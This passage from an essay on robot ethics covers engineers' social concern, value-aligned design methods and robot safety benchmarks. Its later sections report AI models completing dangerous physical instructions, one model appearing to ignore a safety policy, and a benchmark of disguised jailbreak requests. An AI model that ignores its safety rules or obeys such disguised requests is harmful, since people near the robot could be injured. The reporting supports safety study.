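| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |

The students also rated how much they cared about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need. Their average rating fell from 2.90 to 2.72 on a four-point scale between the first and fourth years.

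These students had not become indifferent in Cerqui's sense, since in their third year they still rated professional and ethical responsibilities above 4 out of 5. Their rating for the importance of understanding how people use machines fell the most. This is worrying for the home-care robot, because an engineer who believes firmly in professional ethics but has lost interest in how an old woman lives may not realise that the camera default is an ethical question.

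Cech blames the engineering programmes. Students reported that their programmes emphasised mathematics and science much more than ethics, policy and a broad education, and those who saw less emphasis on the latter three in their first year tended to lose more of their social concern later. She calls this relationship causal, which is too strong for a survey. Her statistical models account for only about 4 to 6 per cent of the differences in how much students changed on the two combined scales. She also had no comparison group outside engineering, so some of the decline may be a general fading of first-year idealism. Engineering students elsewhere have kept a steady level of social concern through four years, which suggests that the decline is not inevitable.

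In a better-known 2014 article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech followed 326 people from their first year until 18 months after graduation. Among graduates who took engineering jobs, interest in public welfare did not recover after college. Students' beliefs differed little between the four institutions, although two of them had tried to teach engineering in new ways.

Cech describes a professional culture that treats ethics and public welfare as marginal to "real" engineering, and she thinks three beliefs sustain it. The first, which she calls depoliticization, is that engineers can and should keep social and cultural concerns out of technical work. This is close to the indifferent position. The second is that technical skills are separate from social skills and more valuable. The third is that success comes from individual talent, training and motivation. This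 last belief probably affects the global-justice position most, because a person who thinks people generally get what they have earned has less reason to ask why some can't afford a robot. In an interview with NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, Cech insisted that this doesn't mean engineers are cold-hearted.

Culture is only part of the explanation, because people also have private reasons for not wanting to feel responsible. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people suspend their own moral standards so that they can do harm without feeling guilty. They may attribute the decision to a superior, spread the blame over a group, or avoid finding out what harm they did. These habits closely resemble the arguments about managers, many hands and distant uses. The resemblance doesn't refute the arguments, because a person can have a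 selfish motive for saying something true, but it suggests a way to check one's own sincerity. An engineer who takes credit for the lives the fall detector saves but blames management for the bedroom videos is probably protecting herself.

Zawieska makes a graver charge in *Disengagement with ethics in robotics as a tacit form of dehumanisation*. She proposes that roboticists who avoid ethics contribute to a tacit dehumanisation, both inside and outside robotics. She assumes that "ethical" essentially means "human". If so, roboticists who leave out ethics leave out something human almost by definition, but it is a much bigger step to conclude that they think less of people or treat them worse.

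Zawieska rightly calls the claim a working hypothesis, since it rests more on an idea of what ethics is than on measurements of what roboticists do. Researchers could test it by comparing teams that discuss ethics with teams that never do. The hypothesis would gain support if the teams that never discuss ethics more often called the old woman "the load", or built robots that users found more degrading. Cech's figures fit it only loosely, because students can lose interest in how people use machines without respecting people any less. As a remedy, Zawieska proposes "lived ethics", in which roboticists reflect on ethics and try to be ethical themselves, as well as applying formal methods.

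### Teaching responsibility in a robotics course

Vekhter and Biswas tried to teach responsibility within two technical courses at the University of Texas at Austin, one for graduate students and one for advanced undergraduates. The students spent most of the term programming model cars to navigate. One week of the course and one of the five assignments covered the social effects of robots.

After some reading and a written assignment, the students did three classes of role play about an invented company, MediBots, which delivers medicines with small vehicles and drones. Each student joined a group of managers, engineers, operations staff or users. On the first day, the engineers had to work out how to protect privacy if remote operators need live pictures from the robots, which is nearly the same problem as the home-care robot's camera. On the second day, they had to halve the price of the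 drones, and everyone considered what would happen if the managers had secretly agreed to share customers' data with advertisers. The third day covered jobs, inequality and how to object to an employer's practices. Students suggested reporting a problem higher up in the company, finding colleagues who agreed with them, and working for small companies where employees have more influence.

An anonymous survey at the end drew 33 responses from the graduate course and 28 from the undergraduate one. Respondents said whether they agreed with statements that express the indifferent position almost exactly, for example that roboticists should "just focus on building robots" and leave their use to others. Almost all the students disagreed and considered the social effects of their technology part of their job.

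Vekhter and Biswas regret not asking the same questions before the module. Without those earlier answers, the students may have held these views all along. After a week of the module, the students also knew which answers their teachers hoped for. Nobody checked what defaults they later chose in their jobs. The survey does show that they welcomed the subject and that several wanted more of it in their courses.

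Cech's 2014 data suggest that more than a week might help. Students later rated the various public-welfare items between 0.26 and 0.35 points higher for each extra point of emphasis they saw their programmes place on ethical and social issues. This is only a correlation, but it covers years of study rather than a single week.

### Roboticists who objected

Some roboticists have publicly treated ethics as part of their job, though they didn't all draw the same practical conclusion. Ronald Arkin, who spoke at Sanremo, published a first-hand account of his ethical quandaries as a practising roboticist in 2008 and a book on how to govern lethal behaviour in autonomous robots a year later. He evidently thought a roboticist could have moral doubts about such machines and still work on the subject.

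Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI since November 2024 (Oreskovic, 2026), resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the US Defense Department. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Kalinowski's complaint was largely about procedure. In a later post, quoted in TAG24's *OpenAI senior robotics executive denounces Pentagon deal in resignation post*, she objected that the company had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails.

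Her role was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) includes a statement from OpenAI that she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division and did not head all of robotics. The agreement was also about AI systems on the Defense Department's secure computers, which are only loosely related to robot hardware, so an engineer who held the indifferent position could easily have considered it someone else's concern. NPR reports that she intends to stay in the field and keep working on "responsible physical AI".

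Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, an American company that builds humanoid robots. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. His central claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), is that Figure abruptly fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports his allegation that he warned them that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also claims that the company gutted a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors, in the same month that it closed a large investment round. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

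The dispute matters to ordinary engineers because they might expect a safety department, among others, to handle ethics for them. If Gruendel's account is true, a colleague who worked on the arm and left its dangers to him, as head of safety, was relying on someone the executives could ignore and then fire. Thubron notes that Figure forecasts more than 200,000 of its robots in factories and homes by 2029.

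## How is a robot made to follow the values a society holds now?

Engineers have four main ways to make a robot follow the values a society holds now. They can design it to meet a published standard, give it explicit norms, poll the public on what it should do, or write a set of rules for its AI model to consult before it acts. These methods handle ordinary manners and obvious dangers fairly well. But with all four, the engineer still has to make moral choices, such as how much an objection counts and what the robot does when no rule fits.

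### Why many roboticists choose conformity

Much research on human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other, aims to make robots conform to social values. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, want researchers to design robots that "align with societal norms and values".

One reason to give a robot fixed rules is that they make it predictable. If a home-care robot always knocks and waits for an answer, the old woman it looks after can undress without worrying that it will come in. A robot that decided each time whether to knock might sometimes make a better decision, but she couldn't relax because she wouldn't know what it would do.

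Predictability also makes a robot safer, because people get hurt when a machine does something they didn't expect. The roboticist Alan Winfield argued for linking safe and ethical behaviour in a talk he summarised in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013). He outlined a robot that simulates each possible action, rules out the unsafe ones and leaves its ordinary controller to choose among the rest. He thought it surprisingly easy to extend this design so that the robot also predicts which action would minimise harm to a person nearby. Winfield conceded that such a robot probably wouldn't satisfy a moral philosopher, but thought its users might trust it more.

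Companies need that trust because they can't sell many robots if families soon stop using them. Some of the roboticists Fleres and colleagues questioned gave acceptance as their reason for caring about ethics. Acceptance is a weaker reason than safety, because customers also accept things that are bad for them.

Many roboticists also doubt that they have the authority to decide for others. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank based mainly at the University of British Columbia, started from the idea that robotics experts do not always know the right ethical choice, according to Motherboard's *Will robots be able to help us die*. Mike Van der Loos, a member of its board, called ethics "an emergent property of a society", which people have to study to understand.

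The public may share this doubt. The initiative ran a reader poll about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing somebody. Moon, Millar and colleagues report in *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable who should die* that respondents preferred to leave the decision to the passenger or lawmakers rather than to manufacturers or designers. Respondents disagreed on which of the two should decide, with lawmakers having significant support among people aged 44 or younger and none among those aged 45 or over.

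The doubt about authority is probably the best argument for conformity. An engineer who has this doubt can follow existing conventions, which people have at least tried out on each other. Conventions can also reflect knowledge that she lacks. She may not know why nurses speak to patients before touching them, but a robot that does the same will startle fewer people. However, the argument applies only where a convention exists, and there are few settled conventions for robots in bedrooms.

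### Standards and codes

The British research council EPSRC published five principles for people who design, build and use robots. One is that robots should comply with existing laws and fundamental rights, including privacy. A programmer can't work out what code to write from a principle this broad, whereas a standard turns a value into testable requirements.

Two later documents are more practical. Under BS 8611, a British standard first published in 2016, designers look for ethical hazards, such as a loss of privacy, much as they look for physical hazards such as sharp edges. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process in which a team finds out what the affected people value, ranks those values and derives technical requirements from them. This process resembles value-sensitive design, which also turns the values of everyone affected into technical requirements.

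Abbo and colleagues made a tool for the first step, finding the relevant values. They reviewed 43 publications on social robots in care, education and private homes, asked two groups of ethics experts to check the values they had found, and put the result on a website called the HRI Value Compass. In their first list, a single value can cover several concerns. "Privacy" includes the consent of bystanders, a robot's constant presence in private spaces and the continuous collection of data. "Autonomy" includes both the independence from other people that a robot can give its user and the possibility that the user may then come to depend on the robot.

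A team could trace the privacy of the old woman's bedroom from value to specification like this:

1. **Value:** privacy.
2. **Norm:** people knock before they enter a bedroom and wait for an answer.
3. **Hazard:** the robot rolls in while she is getting dressed.
4. **Requirement:** the robot must not enter without permission, except in an emergency.
5. **Specification:** the robot stops one metre from the closed door, plays a knocking sound, waits 15 seconds and enters only if it recognises an invitation. If she doesn't answer a second knock and her wristband has registered a fall, it enters anyway.
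6. **Test:** in 200 trials without an emergency, the robot enters uninvited no more than once.

The team took the second line from values society already holds, but had to invent most of the fifth and sixth. Fifteen seconds may be too short for a woman who is hard of hearing, and one uninvited entry in 200 could mean one every few weeks. Safety standards for industrial robots are often more definite. ISO/TS 15066, for example, gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people, but there is no equivalent guidance for embarrassment.

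When two values conflict, a standard such as IEEE 7000 requires the team to discuss the conflict and record its decision, but leaves the choice to the team. In the example, the team used the wristband to determine when safety outweighs privacy. It could instead have let the robot enter after any long silence, which would find more falls but also interrupt more naps. When a standard has no clause for a situation, the team can do its own hazard analysis; otherwise, the robot does whatever the programmers happened to write.

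### Explicit norms

A robot can also store norms as data and look them up while it works. The psychologist Bertram Malle, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues have worked on norms in a form with three parts: a context, an action, and "must", "may" or "must not". Some norms for the home-care robot would be:

| Context | Action | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bedroom door closed, no answer | enter | must not |
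| Bedroom door open, the woman is reading | enter | may |
| The woman calls for help | go to her | must |
| A visitor is present | mention her medicines | must not |

Engineers can write such norms by hand or have the robot learn them from people's judgements. Suppose 46 of 50 people say a robot must not enter when nobody has answered its knock. The robot can then store "must not" with a strength of 92 per cent. It should also store the number of respondents. If the 50 are a random sample, the share in the whole population probably lies between about 81 and 98 per cent. With only five respondents, four of whom said "must not", the share could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, and the robot would have little reason to rely on it.

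The woman or her daughter can read and correct this list of norms more easily than a program in which the manners are scattered through thousands of lines of code. When the robot stays outside the door, it can also report which norm stopped it. But the judgements may contain prejudices, which the robot would learn along with the manners.

Norms of this kind conflict easily. If the woman calls for help from behind a closed door, one norm requires the robot to go to her and another forbids it to enter. An engineer can rank the norms so that helping always takes priority, add an exception to the context ("no answer and no call for help"), or give each norm a weight and have the robot break the one with the lower weight. People's answers about single norms don't determine which option the engineer should choose. The engineer could also ask them about combinations of norms, but the number of combinations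 grows very quickly as norms are added.

Some conflicts are between people. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot works for the individual in front of it, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. If the woman tells the home-care robot in confidence that she has stopped taking her tablets, the norm of keeping confidences conflicts with the norm of informing her doctor. Human carers have professional boundaries that help them in such cases, and Arnold and Scheutz think engineers can learn from these. But a robot differs from a human carer in important ways, because it can watch her unseen and may be connected to a network.

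Missing norms are even more common. A robot with 100 possible actions in 200 contexts has 20,000 combinations to cover, and collecting 30 opinions on each would take 600,000 answers. The engineer therefore needs a default for cases that no norm covers. A robot that may do anything no norm forbids will be useful but sometimes shocking, while one that may do only what a norm permits will often do nothing.

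Arnold and Scheutz describe a domestic robot that plays a clapping game with a child. The child makes a mistake and pushes the robot in frustration, and a parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot recognises that the child is upset, shows a game on its chest screen and motions for the child to sit in its warm lap. People have norms about interfering when somebody else disciplines a child, but those norms apply to people such as aunts and neighbours, and it is hard to guess what raters would want a household robot to do.

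### Polling the public about lifts

The Open Roboethics initiative tried a more direct method. AJung Moon, one of its founders, describes the experiment in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). A robot has to deliver mail by lift and meets a person with whom it cannot share the ride. The 12 scenarios vary whether the person is empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair, whether the person is waiting for the lift or already inside it, and whether the mail is urgent.

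Eight people ranked four robot behaviours for each scenario in an online survey. The robot could let the person have the lift, do nothing, tell the person about its urgent mail and ask them to get out, or explain its errand and ask whether they were in a hurry.

| Mail | Most appropriate | Least appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent | explain and ask | do nothing |
| Not urgent | let the person have the lift | refuse to yield |

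These answers were the same whether the person was in a wheelchair, carrying something heavy or empty-handed.

The team then trained a PR2, a research robot made by the American company Willow Garage. A learning algorithm tried different behaviours in each scenario. It received the largest reward for the behaviour that respondents had ranked most appropriate and the largest penalty for the one they had ranked least appropriate. Training continued until it picked the top-ranked behaviour every time. The result was in effect a lookup table with 12 rows, though two would have been enough because only urgency changed the top answer.

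The Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* claims that the project brought "the moral and social norms of the stakeholders" into the design of the robot's behaviour. A survey of eight people is too small to support that claim, and Moon more modestly calls it a pilot. Even if 31 per cent of the population disagreed with an answer, eight randomly chosen people would all support it about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also wrote the four options, so respondents could not choose an alternative such as having the robot take the next lift and telephone the boss to say that the mail will be late.

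Veruggio and Operto co-wrote both conference papers on the project with others. Veruggio had warned in 2005 that the values behind "good" and "bad" are relative, and a poll at least shows whose values the robot follows.

When respondents disagree, the method follows the most popular behaviour. As Moon describes the training, a behaviour that wins narrowly earns the same reward as a unanimous choice, so the robot doesn't learn that an answer was controversial. In a new situation, the robot uses the closest scenario. For example, a man holding a sleeping baby would presumably count as a person carrying something heavy.

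Because respondents wanted the robot to talk to people when its errand was urgent, Moon instead suggested that robots may need better communication and negotiation more than they need principles. This would also be a kind of conformity, but to the wishes of the person at the lift rather than the average opinion of survey respondents. The home-care robot could often ask the woman what she wants, but not when she is unconscious, and her wishes may also affect her daughter or a visitor.

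Later polls on care robots came closer to the old woman's situation. One asked whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. More than 320 people took part, and the answer depended on who owned the robot, according to Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink*. One respondent wanted robots to "be wrong once in a while", which surprised a mostly technical team that had assumed a robot should do the right thing as often as possible.

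Before the survey, Vanderelst explained in *Survey evaluate ethics of health related privacy with care robots* that if most people agreed on how a care robot should weigh health against privacy, engineers might be able to design a robot with agreed ethical behaviour. If opinions varied widely, users might have to adjust the robot substantially before it started work. This is a sensible way to use a poll, because the amount of disagreement helps to decide what the manufacturer should set and what the user should choose.

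### How much does an objection count?

Even a perfect poll doesn't settle what a robot should do when politeness has a drawback. Suppose the home-care robot is carrying tea down the corridor, where the woman and a visitor are talking. It can pass between them in 10 seconds or go round them through the kitchen in 16. Of the people who rated the two routes, 80 per cent object to the first and 10 per cent to the second.

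An engineer might have the robot choose the route with the lower cost, where

cost = time in seconds + *w* × share of raters who object.

The weight of an objection, *w*, is the number of seconds the robot would spend to turn an action that everybody objects to into one that nobody objects to.

| Route | Time | Share objecting | Cost if *w* = 10 | Cost if *w* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
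| Between the two people | 10 s | 0.8 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Round them | 16 s | 0.1 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 16 + 0.5 = 16.5 |

With *w* = 10 the robot goes around them, and with *w* = 5 it rolls between them. The two routes have the same total when 10 + 0.8*w* = 16 + 0.1*w*, which gives *w* = 6/0.7, or about 8.6. The raters' opinions are identical in both columns, so the engineer's choice of *w* decides how the robot behaves.

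She could try to avoid the choice by asking the raters how long a detour they would want. Some will say three seconds and others a minute, so she would have to choose between the average and the median, which may lie on opposite sides of 8.6. She would also have to decide whether the visitor's annoyance counts as much as the woman's.

A strict rule has the same problem. If the robot must never do anything that more than half of the raters object to, it always goes round, even if the kitchen door is locked, the only other way is through the garden, and the robot is carrying an inhaler instead of tea. Instead of choosing *w*, the engineer has chosen the 50 per cent threshold and decided that time doesn't matter.

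Conformity therefore still requires the engineer's own judgement. The poll narrows her choice considerably, though, because no positive *w* would make the robot take a route that was both slower and less popular. She can also write *w* down and explain it, and the woman could change it with a setting that runs from "politer" to "faster".

### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a set of written rules that a robot's AI model uses to judge or choose actions. Engineers put the text before each request to the model, so the rules can be in ordinary English. This was impossible for most of the history of robotics. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists dismissed the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 2009 because nobody could program a law written in English. Asimov's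 three laws forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and require it to obey orders and to protect itself, in that order of priority.

The Google DeepMind team generated its rules from examples. It started with pictures that robots and people had recorded in ordinary homes and offices. An AI model generated a change that would make a scene risky, such as placing a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then generated several situations for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each situation, and candidate rules to prevent the bad ones. Another step collected rules into a constitution, adding a rule only if it was new and did not conflict ethically with the others.

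The team used the pictures, hospital reports of injuries and some invented dilemmas to build a test called the ASIMOV benchmark. The model reads an instruction and its context and decides whether the instruction violates the constitution. People labelled 1,140 of the test items as desirable or undesirable, and the score is the share of these labels that the model's answers match. The score therefore measures how closely the model conforms to what the raters approve of, so a model would have to match their mistakes as well to score 100 per cent.

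The researchers tested each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, the model used the rules together with its own sense of good and bad. In adversary mode, they also instructed it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow the constitution strictly, so a good score had to come mostly from the written rules.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
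| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team reports 84.3 per cent as its best result. Most of the improvement over having no constitution comes from adversary mode, and in normal mode the longest constitution added only about four percentage points. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because without a constitution the model had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in normal mode. It contains little guidance about hot stoves and wet floors, so most of the knowledge must have come from the model's training. An engineer who gives a robot a short constitution is relying mainly on values the model got from its developer and its training data.

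A long constitution reduces this dependence but is hard to check. The best one has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues advise people to review a constitution carefully before using it, but few families would read one this long. The 32-rule version is 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower on average.

The team had an AI model fill gaps in the rules by finding a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amending the rule to cover it, and repeating. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing a life-saving operation because surgery injures the patient, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. Five rounds of amendment raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but ten rounds lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent.

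Conflicts and odd rules remained. In a live demonstration, the model rejected cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The team counts the banana as a failure of common sense but regards the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. Another generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. That rule might suit some hospitals, but in the old woman's flat it could leave the robot in the corridor while she lay on the bedroom floor.

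For these reasons, Sermanet and colleagues think that no constitution can be perfect and that a model has to interpret the rules with common sense. They want each organisation to edit the rules for its own setting, rather than have one constitution for all robots. They also suggest that the people concerned vote on what is desirable, which raises the question of who those people are.

### Do robots keep to their rules?

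Judging a sentence is easier than looking at a room and acting in it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, extended the benchmark with videos and with pictures in which a robot has to respect its own physical limits. In one example, the model was told that the robot could lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and had to point to the objects the robot could safely pick up. The team drew on safety standards for industrial robots to choose these limits, so the test combined a constitution-like instruction with a standard.

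The best models of September 2025 recognised the likely injury in a written scene 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did worse at judging what an action would do, with a top score of 74 per cent. In the tests with pictures, the models violated the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. A model could therefore identify heavy objects as dangerous and still point to one that the robot couldn't hold.

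In July 2026, Google DeepMind added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it measures whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is a better response to a missing norm than guessing. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's new planning model halted a humanoid robot when somebody came near and let it resume once the area was clear. But a home-care robot can't always stop when a person is close, because it has to steady the woman it cares for when she gets up.

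Outside tests have been less reassuring. The RoboHarm evaluation gave AI models controlling a pair of robot arms five dangerous instructions, 20 times each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 of the 100 instructions on safety grounds and completed 34, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused two and completed 60, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. All of Claude's refusals were for the instruction to stab a baby doll. It completed 16 of its 20 attempts to heat a can of compressed air, which may explode. The model therefore seems to have recognised an act that looks wicked but injures nobody more reliably than one that is dangerous. The evaluation used only one wording for each instruction, and different phrasing might change the numbers.

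An extra layer of safety rules can help. *LEASH* (2026) tested one with several current models. In simulation, it reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm from 11.23 per cent to zero without making it less useful. On a physical robot, four of the models caused no harm in 13 runs each. With so few runs, a robot that causes harm one time in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of causing none. Another model, Grok 4.7, still caused harm in five of 13 runs on the physical robot with the layer in place, partly because of unsteady movement rather than bad decisions. In simulation, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at times appeared to ignore the safety policy, which is a basic weakness of any method that depends on a model reading and obeying its rules.

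The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests whether somebody can trick a robot into an unsafe action by disguising the request. Google DeepMind announced it on 10 November 2026 together with a new robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5 per cent of the attempts, while the earlier planning model resisted 82 per cent, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent. The two accounts may refer to different measures, but both show a large improvement. Infobae notes that the figures come from the company and that nobody outside it has verified them. Resistance to tricks is also weak evidence of good manners, since a robot could refuse every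 disguised request to hurt the woman and still walk in on her without knocking.

In the model card for its July planning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure somebody. Under those terms, the old woman's robot could use the model to plan how to put away the shopping, but not how to help her out of her chair.

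## Whose values count as society's values?

In practice, society's values are usually the values of the people a designer happened to ask, or her own if she asked nobody. Before anyone can measure what society approves of, somebody has to decide who belongs to it and how much each person counts. Veruggio's remark that "good" and "bad" express the contemporary values of industrialised countries is therefore a serious objection to the conformity position, but it doesn't prove that all values are equally good. The usual replies are universal principles, local adaptation, user choice and wider participation, and each answers only part of the objection.

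### Different values and equally good values

The remark can mean that people in different societies approve of different things, and that robots mostly follow what people in rich societies approve of. This is a factual claim that surveys can test. The remark can also mean that no society's values are better than another's, which is a philosophical claim that surveys can't settle.

The factual claim doesn't prove the philosophical one. If people in two countries disagree about whether a robot may film an old woman in her bedroom, those in one country may be wrong.

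In *The Relativistic Car*, Pölzler (2021) argues that engineers should at least take moral relativism seriously, meaning the view that the moral beliefs of the majority in a society determine what is right there. The best-known defence of relativism starts from moral diversity. It seems implausible that whole cultures are badly mistaken about morality, so perhaps each has its own moral truth. Pölzler notes that a relativist would still have to show that the disagreements are really about morality and not about facts, that there is no good explanation, such as bias, for how so many people could be wrong, and that relativism explains the disagreements better than nihilism, the view that there are no moral truths.

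The requirement that disagreements be really about morality is hard to meet for care robots. Suppose most people in one country reject a robot that sends pictures of an old woman to her daughter. They may value privacy more than people in a neighbouring country do. Or they may value it just as much, but know that their police read such data, or that most daughters there live next door and don't need pictures. In that case, people in the neighbouring country would probably reject the robot too under the same conditions.

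Relativism would also fit poorly with Veruggio's objection. If majority beliefs make an action right, a robot that follows an industrialised country's values acts rightly there, so the conformity position is correct within that country. The objection would then apply only to exported robots. People who call it unfair to impose rich countries' values on poor ones also usually mean that it is unfair whatever people in the rich countries believe, and a relativist can't easily say that.

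### What the Moral Machine found

The largest body of evidence on how such values differ concerns self-driving cars. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched an online game in June 2016 in which players decided what such a car should do when it can't avoid killing somebody. Each session contained 13 accidents, and in each the player chose which of two groups would survive. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

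Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, calculated nine scores for each, and let an algorithm group the countries with similar scores. It produced three clusters:

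| Cluster | Main members | Some differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western | North America and many European countries | the comparison for the two below |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | stronger preference for women and fit people, weaker preference for humans over pets |

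These are mostly differences in how strong a preference is. Players in Eastern countries also tended to spare the young, but less often. Such differences matter when a robot has to weigh one value against another, as the home-care robot does when it chooses between a quick route and a polite one. Two societies can agree that speed and politeness are both good and still want the robot to take different routes.

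Players also favoured high-status characters more in countries with greater economic inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest that daily contact with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that a general tolerance of inequality may explain both the inequality and the preference. If they are right, a company that copied this preference into its robots would treat an effect of an unequal society as that society's ideal.

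### Objections to the method

The players chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues admit that the players may not represent their countries. They describe the players as probably similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who will buy driverless cars first. This weakens the study most in poor countries, where it would be most useful. The few people there who find a game about driverless cars, offered first in English and later in nine other languages, may resemble players in Boston more than they resemble their own grandparents. The real differences between countries could therefore be larger than the measured ones.

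The game also forced a choice between two outcomes. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports other research in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this produced the best result. The Moral Machine did not offer that option. Its characters were always recognisable and their deaths certain, although a real car would have to estimate who the people were and whether they would die.

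Other critics object to using the answers at all. *What should AI see?* (2022) mentions the objection that a car may violate people's rights just by sorting them into categories such as "homeless". *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) calls it a category mistake to test machines with dilemmas, because philosophers invented them for a different purpose. According to *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), preferences are facts about people, so it is doubtful that any way of adding them up can show what is right.

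The last objection is correct, but it only partly applies to Awad and colleagues. They write that the public's preferences need not be the main authority on policy, and that policymakers who overrule those preferences should expect to explain why. Yet they also hope that people will decide together what is right and that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences". A survey can help warn policymakers about a backlash, but to justify making machines follow the public's preferences, somebody would have to argue that those preferences are good.

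### Sixty-five per cent or forty-five

Even with honest answers to a good question, the result can depend on who is in the sample. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people in two countries whether they would accept a home robot that monitors an old person. In country A, 630 of 900 respondents say yes, which is 70 per cent. In country B, 20 of 100 do, which is 20 per cent. The company can combine these figures in several ways:

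| Method | Calculation | Acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count every respondent once | (630 + 20) / 1,000 | 65% |
| Give each country equal weight | (70 + 20) / 2 | 45% |
| Weight by population, if B has four times as many people as A | (1 × 70 + 4 × 20) / 5 | 30% |

So the company can truthfully report either that most people accept the robot or that most don't. If *a* is the weight given to country A, from 0 to 1, acceptance is 20 + 50*a* per cent. A majority accepts the robot only if *a* is above 0.6. With one vote per respondent, *a* is 0.9, only because the company found it easier to recruit people in A.

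Four in five of an old woman's neighbours in B reject the robot, and none of these averages describes their views. If the company sells the same machine in both countries, the "society's values" her robot follows will not be those of her own society.

Real samples can be much more lopsided. Among the 130 countries in the Moral Machine's clusters, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, a more than 4,400-fold difference. Countries with many respondents count most in the worldwide averages, but the cluster analysis gives each country its own scores, so the smallest samples count as much as the largest.

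Surveying more people from the same public doesn't solve this. Arras and Cerqui's survey of 2,000 people, reported in 2005, was an early attempt to measure what the public wanted from robots. If 2,000 people are a random sample, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but that margin applies only to the public from which the sample was drawn. An engineer who wanted to know about people elsewhere would learn more from 200 interviews there than from another 2,000 in the original location.

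Averaging people's values can also leave a minority with disproportionately little influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal to work out how much weight each person gives to different features of a situation, average those weights, and have the machine apply the average. They found that a minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes, even if everybody answers honestly.

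For example, suppose people in A, who make up nine tenths of the respondents, judge robots only by safety, while people in B judge them only by privacy. The averaged weights are 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for privacy. When A prefers one design and B another, the average favours B's choice only if the difference in privacy is more than nine times the difference in safety. If designs differ in every direction equally often, as Feffer and colleagues assume, B gets its choice in about 7 per cent of disputes, although it has 10 per cent of the respondents. B's share drops further if the two countries' priorities are more directly opposed, to about 2 per cent when the angle between them is 150 degrees instead of 90.

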